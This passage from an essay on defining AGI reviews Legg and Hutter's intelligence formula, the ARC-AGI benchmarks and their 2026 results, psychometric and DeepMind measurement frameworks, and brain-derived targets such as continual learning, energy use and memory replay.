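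The weights are the most doubtful part. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In their example, the expected answer to an IQ test question that gives 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. A preference for simplicity helps only where the patterns really are simple, and Legg and Hutter's formula assumes that they mostly are.

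The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable language. But a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a sufficiently contrived language can make almost any agent score as very intelligent or very unintelligent.

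The formula doesn't define a human-level score either. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score especially well, since much of the brain is specialized for input from human senses. So the formula is a good account of what "general" could mean, but engineers can't use it to determine when they have built AGI.

### Learning new games

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thought skill alone was a misleading measure, because engineers can produce it by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand, the quicker one is more intelligent by this standard.

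Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with colored grids. The test taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Language models did badly until late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to succeed.

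The foundation released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The winning entry in that year's contest solved 24% of them. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner in December 2026 solved 91.25%.

Some of the progress on grid puzzles may come from training on similar puzzles. The puzzle files store each color as a number, and the ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct numbers for the colors in its reasoning without being given them. The model had probably seen many ARC puzzles during training.

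ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many moves the player makes compared with people new to the game, so a player who wins by blind trial and error still scores poorly. The best AI systems scored below 1% that month.

In September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. It used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that by December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with preserved reasoning and 70.3% without, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the notes-only setup with 81.2%. In the spring ARC Prize had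 argued that reasoning models fell short of AGI partly because they coped poorly with novel domains. About six months later, the results no longer supported that argument, at least for novel games.

The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its test covers only part of this. The score counts moves in the game but not the thinking between them, although GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000. It also leaves out the trillions of words in a model's training. Chollet's original proposal would have counted prior experience against a system, but nobody knows how to compare those words with a human childhood. The results therefore show that the best systems learn new games efficiently after training, but not whether they learn efficiently from the start.

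The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas. The foundation describes the gap between AI and humans as a moving target by definition. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it means no particular ARC score will count as reaching AGI.

### An intelligence test for machines

Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They use factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges the results in layers, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes as general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom.

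*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this theory to define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems in ten areas of ability, worth 10% each, using tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
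| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the much stronger systems released since have no official score under their method.

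The total can mislead as a measure of progress toward AGI, because a system that remembered nothing from one day to the next would still get 90% if it were perfect at everything else. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. This objection doesn't affect the definition, because AGI requires 100% and changing the weights wouldn't change which systems reach it.

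Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten faculties and gives no total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

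Their protocol has three stages. Evaluators give the system a range of tasks for each faculty, using questions the system's makers haven't seen. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they plot, for each faculty, the percentage of people the system beats.

Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the people in the sample. But probably only a minority of people are above the median on all ten. The share would be one in 1,024 if the faculties were independent, and it is higher because they aren't.

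The framework has not yet produced a published score for a real system, and the profiles in the paper describe three hypothetical systems. It is more of a plan than a measurement, because half the faculties still need good tests. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

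### Targets taken from the brain

A brain feature is required for general intelligence only if a system without it would lack general intelligence. One can often check this by imagining a person without the feature.

In 2023 Zador and a large group of colleagues, including Hawkins and Sejnowski, proposed the embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal has to handle its surroundings as skillfully as a real one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, or an artificial squirrel jump through trees. Zador's group reasoned that such abilities took hundreds of millions of years to evolve and that language and mathematics came late and built on them. In Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Language models can now pass that test, and in a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen,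 judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

People who are paralyzed from the neck down are no less intelligent for it, so general intelligence doesn't require control of a body. AI systems have also learned to prove theorems without first learning physical skills such as dam building. The embodied Turing test is still a good target for robots, but passing it doesn't reveal much about mechanisms, since the digital sphinx walked like a fly even though it had a worm's connectome.

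Learning from little data is closer to a requirement. Ganguli estimates that a large language model trains on about ten trillion words, 100,000 times the roughly hundred million that a person encounters. He thinks part of the difference is that adults choose what to show children and in what order, and children run their own small experiments, while a model mostly gets text in no helpful order.

But the comparison depends on whether it includes initial training. If Zador is right about innate wiring, a language model has to learn in training some of what people inherit through evolution. GPT-6 Astra was trained on far more words than any person encounters, yet it learned new games in fewer moves. A system that needed a million examples of every new task would clearly lack general intelligence, but needing a vast amount of initial training does not rule it out if the system then learns new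 tasks quickly.

Continual learning, which means acquiring new knowledge without losing the old, has a stronger claim to being a target. General intelligence includes the ability to learn, so a system that permanently stopped learning once released would lack part of it. This argument does not require any particular method of learning. Brains learn by changing their synapses, but a machine could perhaps learn by keeping good notes.

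Energy use is a property of brains, not of intelligence. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. A person whose brain needed 2,000 watts would be just as intelligent, but that brain would use about 41,000 kilocalories a day. Ganguli points out that training a large model can draw tens of megawatts, about a million times as much power as a brain. The gap in total energy is smaller, because training takes months and growing up takes decades. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, while a 20-megawatt training run that lasts 100 days uses 48,000 megawatt-hours, roughly 14,000 times as much.

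Ganguli attributes much of the energy gap between AI and the brain to digital computing, which uses energy to make every step fast and reliable. Individual steps in the brain are slow and often fail, but the overall result is usually good enough. A neuron adds its inputs by letting voltages combine, whereas a digital chip needs many transistors to add two numbers. These ideas are useful for making AI cheaper, and cost may determine how widely people can use it.

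In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, compared several ways of estimating how much computing power is needed to match the brain. The most direct starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second, and reproducing the effect of a spike takes between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations, matching the brain takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Physics provides a rough upper limit. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

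Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. A single Nvidia H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about that many at low precision and draws up to 700 watts. If his estimate is right, hardware for running an AGI stopped being the main obstacle years ago. But a computer can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second without doing anything intelligent, so the figure is useful for planning but not as a test of whether a system is an AGI.

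Byrnes proposes a target for how an artificial general intelligence should be organized. He divides the brain into a learning system, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, and a steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He thinks the learning system makes up about 96% of the brain's volume and starts out knowing almost nothing. The steering system contains innate drives and determines which outcomes the animal finds good or bad.

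A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge shows why Byrnes separates the learning system from the steering system. The researchers taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although it had never brought them anything pleasant. On Byrnes's account, the learning system still predicted salt, but the steering system now treated salt as good. A learner that stored only the value of past rewards would have stayed away.

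Any system that pursues goals needs a way to rank outcomes, so it needs something to serve as a steering system. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the reward does this. But an AGI could do without animal preferences such as a taste for salt.

### Long-term memory from both ends

The two approaches can help each other most clearly on long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues test storage by asking a model about an earlier session, such as an address the user mentioned that morning or the end of a draft novel from the day before. GPT-5 scored zero on this, but it got 4% out of 10% for working memory and another 4% for retrieving what it had learned in training. An engineer can tell from these scores that the model could follow a conversation and recall facts from its training but couldn't turn the conversation into lasting knowledge, though the test doesn't show how to fix this.

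If we tried to remedy this by training the network a little more on each day's conversations, it could lose some of what it had already learned. McClelland's 1995 theory of fast and slow memory systems, known as complementary learning systems, explains why. Suppose a tiny network predicts whether an animal flies by adding two weights, one that applies to all birds and one that applies only to penguins. It has learned that birds fly, so the bird weight is 1 and the penguin weight is 0. Now it trains on penguins alone, for which the right answer is 0. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, because both apply to penguins, and they end up at 0.5 and −0.5. The network is now right about penguins, but its answer for other birds has fallen from 1 to 0.5. If the training alternates between penguins and other birds, the weights settle at 1 and −1, and both answers are right.

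In the theory, the hippocampus is the brain's fast system. It later replays events to the cortex, the slow system, which therefore learns from a mixture of new and old experience. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton, one of McClelland's coauthors, had found that place cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity in which replay happens, and the rats learned a maze more slowly.

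DeepMind's Atari-playing agent, described in *Nature* in 2015, used a similar method called experience replay. It stored its last million moments of play and trained on random samples of them, rather than only on the most recent ones. When the team removed only replay, the agent's score at Breakout fell from about 317 to 10. Hassabis and his colleagues credit the brain theory as an inspiration, but Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay to AI by 1992, three years before the theory appeared. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why the method works than where engineers got it.

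The systems of 2026 mostly solve the problem differently. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system whose agents write files while they play, recording confirmed rules, ruled-out ideas and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar benefit from preserving a model's earlier reasoning and compressing long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game this way, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

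Reynolds says that models use methods such as external storage to "fake persistence". Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They leave the labels "short-term" and "long-term" out of their list because these may apply only to human brains. Their approach seems better for deciding what a system can do, since where the memory is stored makes little difference to a user if the system reliably remembers last week's conversation.

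Notes still leave out a kind of learning in the brain theory, in which practice changes the network itself. The amnesic patient H.M. got better at tracing a star in a mirror but couldn't remember having practiced. An agent with notes and fixed weights is roughly the reverse, because it has a record of the practice but has to reread it each time. Notes work for the rules of a game, but they may work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, or after ten years, when there are too many to read.

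Replay might help with that too. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues continued training language models on new text mixed with some of the old. When the new text was also English, about 5% old text and adjustments to the learning rate were enough to keep most of the earlier knowledge. For German text, they used 25%.

### Whether the targets ask for the right things

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a test that works on people may not measure the same property in a machine. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model derives its abilities from differences between people, and AI systems may differ in other ways. For example, repeating a long list of digits is evidence of good working memory in a person, but a language model can often just copy the list from its input.

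Some evidence suggests that AI abilities divide differently from human ones. In 2023 Burnell and three colleagues analyzed how 29 language models performed on 27 tasks. Three factors explained most of the differences between the models: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling. These match neither the ten areas of Hendrycks and colleagues nor the ten faculties that Burnell later helped to define. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human faculties may not matter in AI and that AI systems will have abilities that don't fit the list.

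One could defend using human tests for AGI by arguing that AGI means matching what people can do. A driving examiner can check parking and overtaking separately even if a self-driving car handles both with one network. This argument is good as long as examiners test every ability they care about. A psychologist can infer a lot about a person's untested abilities from twenty questions because those abilities are correlated in people, but an examiner would have to check whether they are also correlated in a machine before making the same inference.

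Targets taken from the brain may instead include details that don't matter. A builder who insisted on spikes, 20 watts and a hippocampus could spend decades copying things that aren't necessary for intelligence. Defenders can reply that the brain is still the best example of some abilities, such as learning for a lifetime without a complete retraining, and that nobody knows in advance which details make them possible. The Atari agent suggests that engineers can find out by building a detail into a working system, then removing it and seeing what the system can no longer do. Replay passed this test for Breakout, but low power use would not, because a system that used more power to run the same program would give the same answers.
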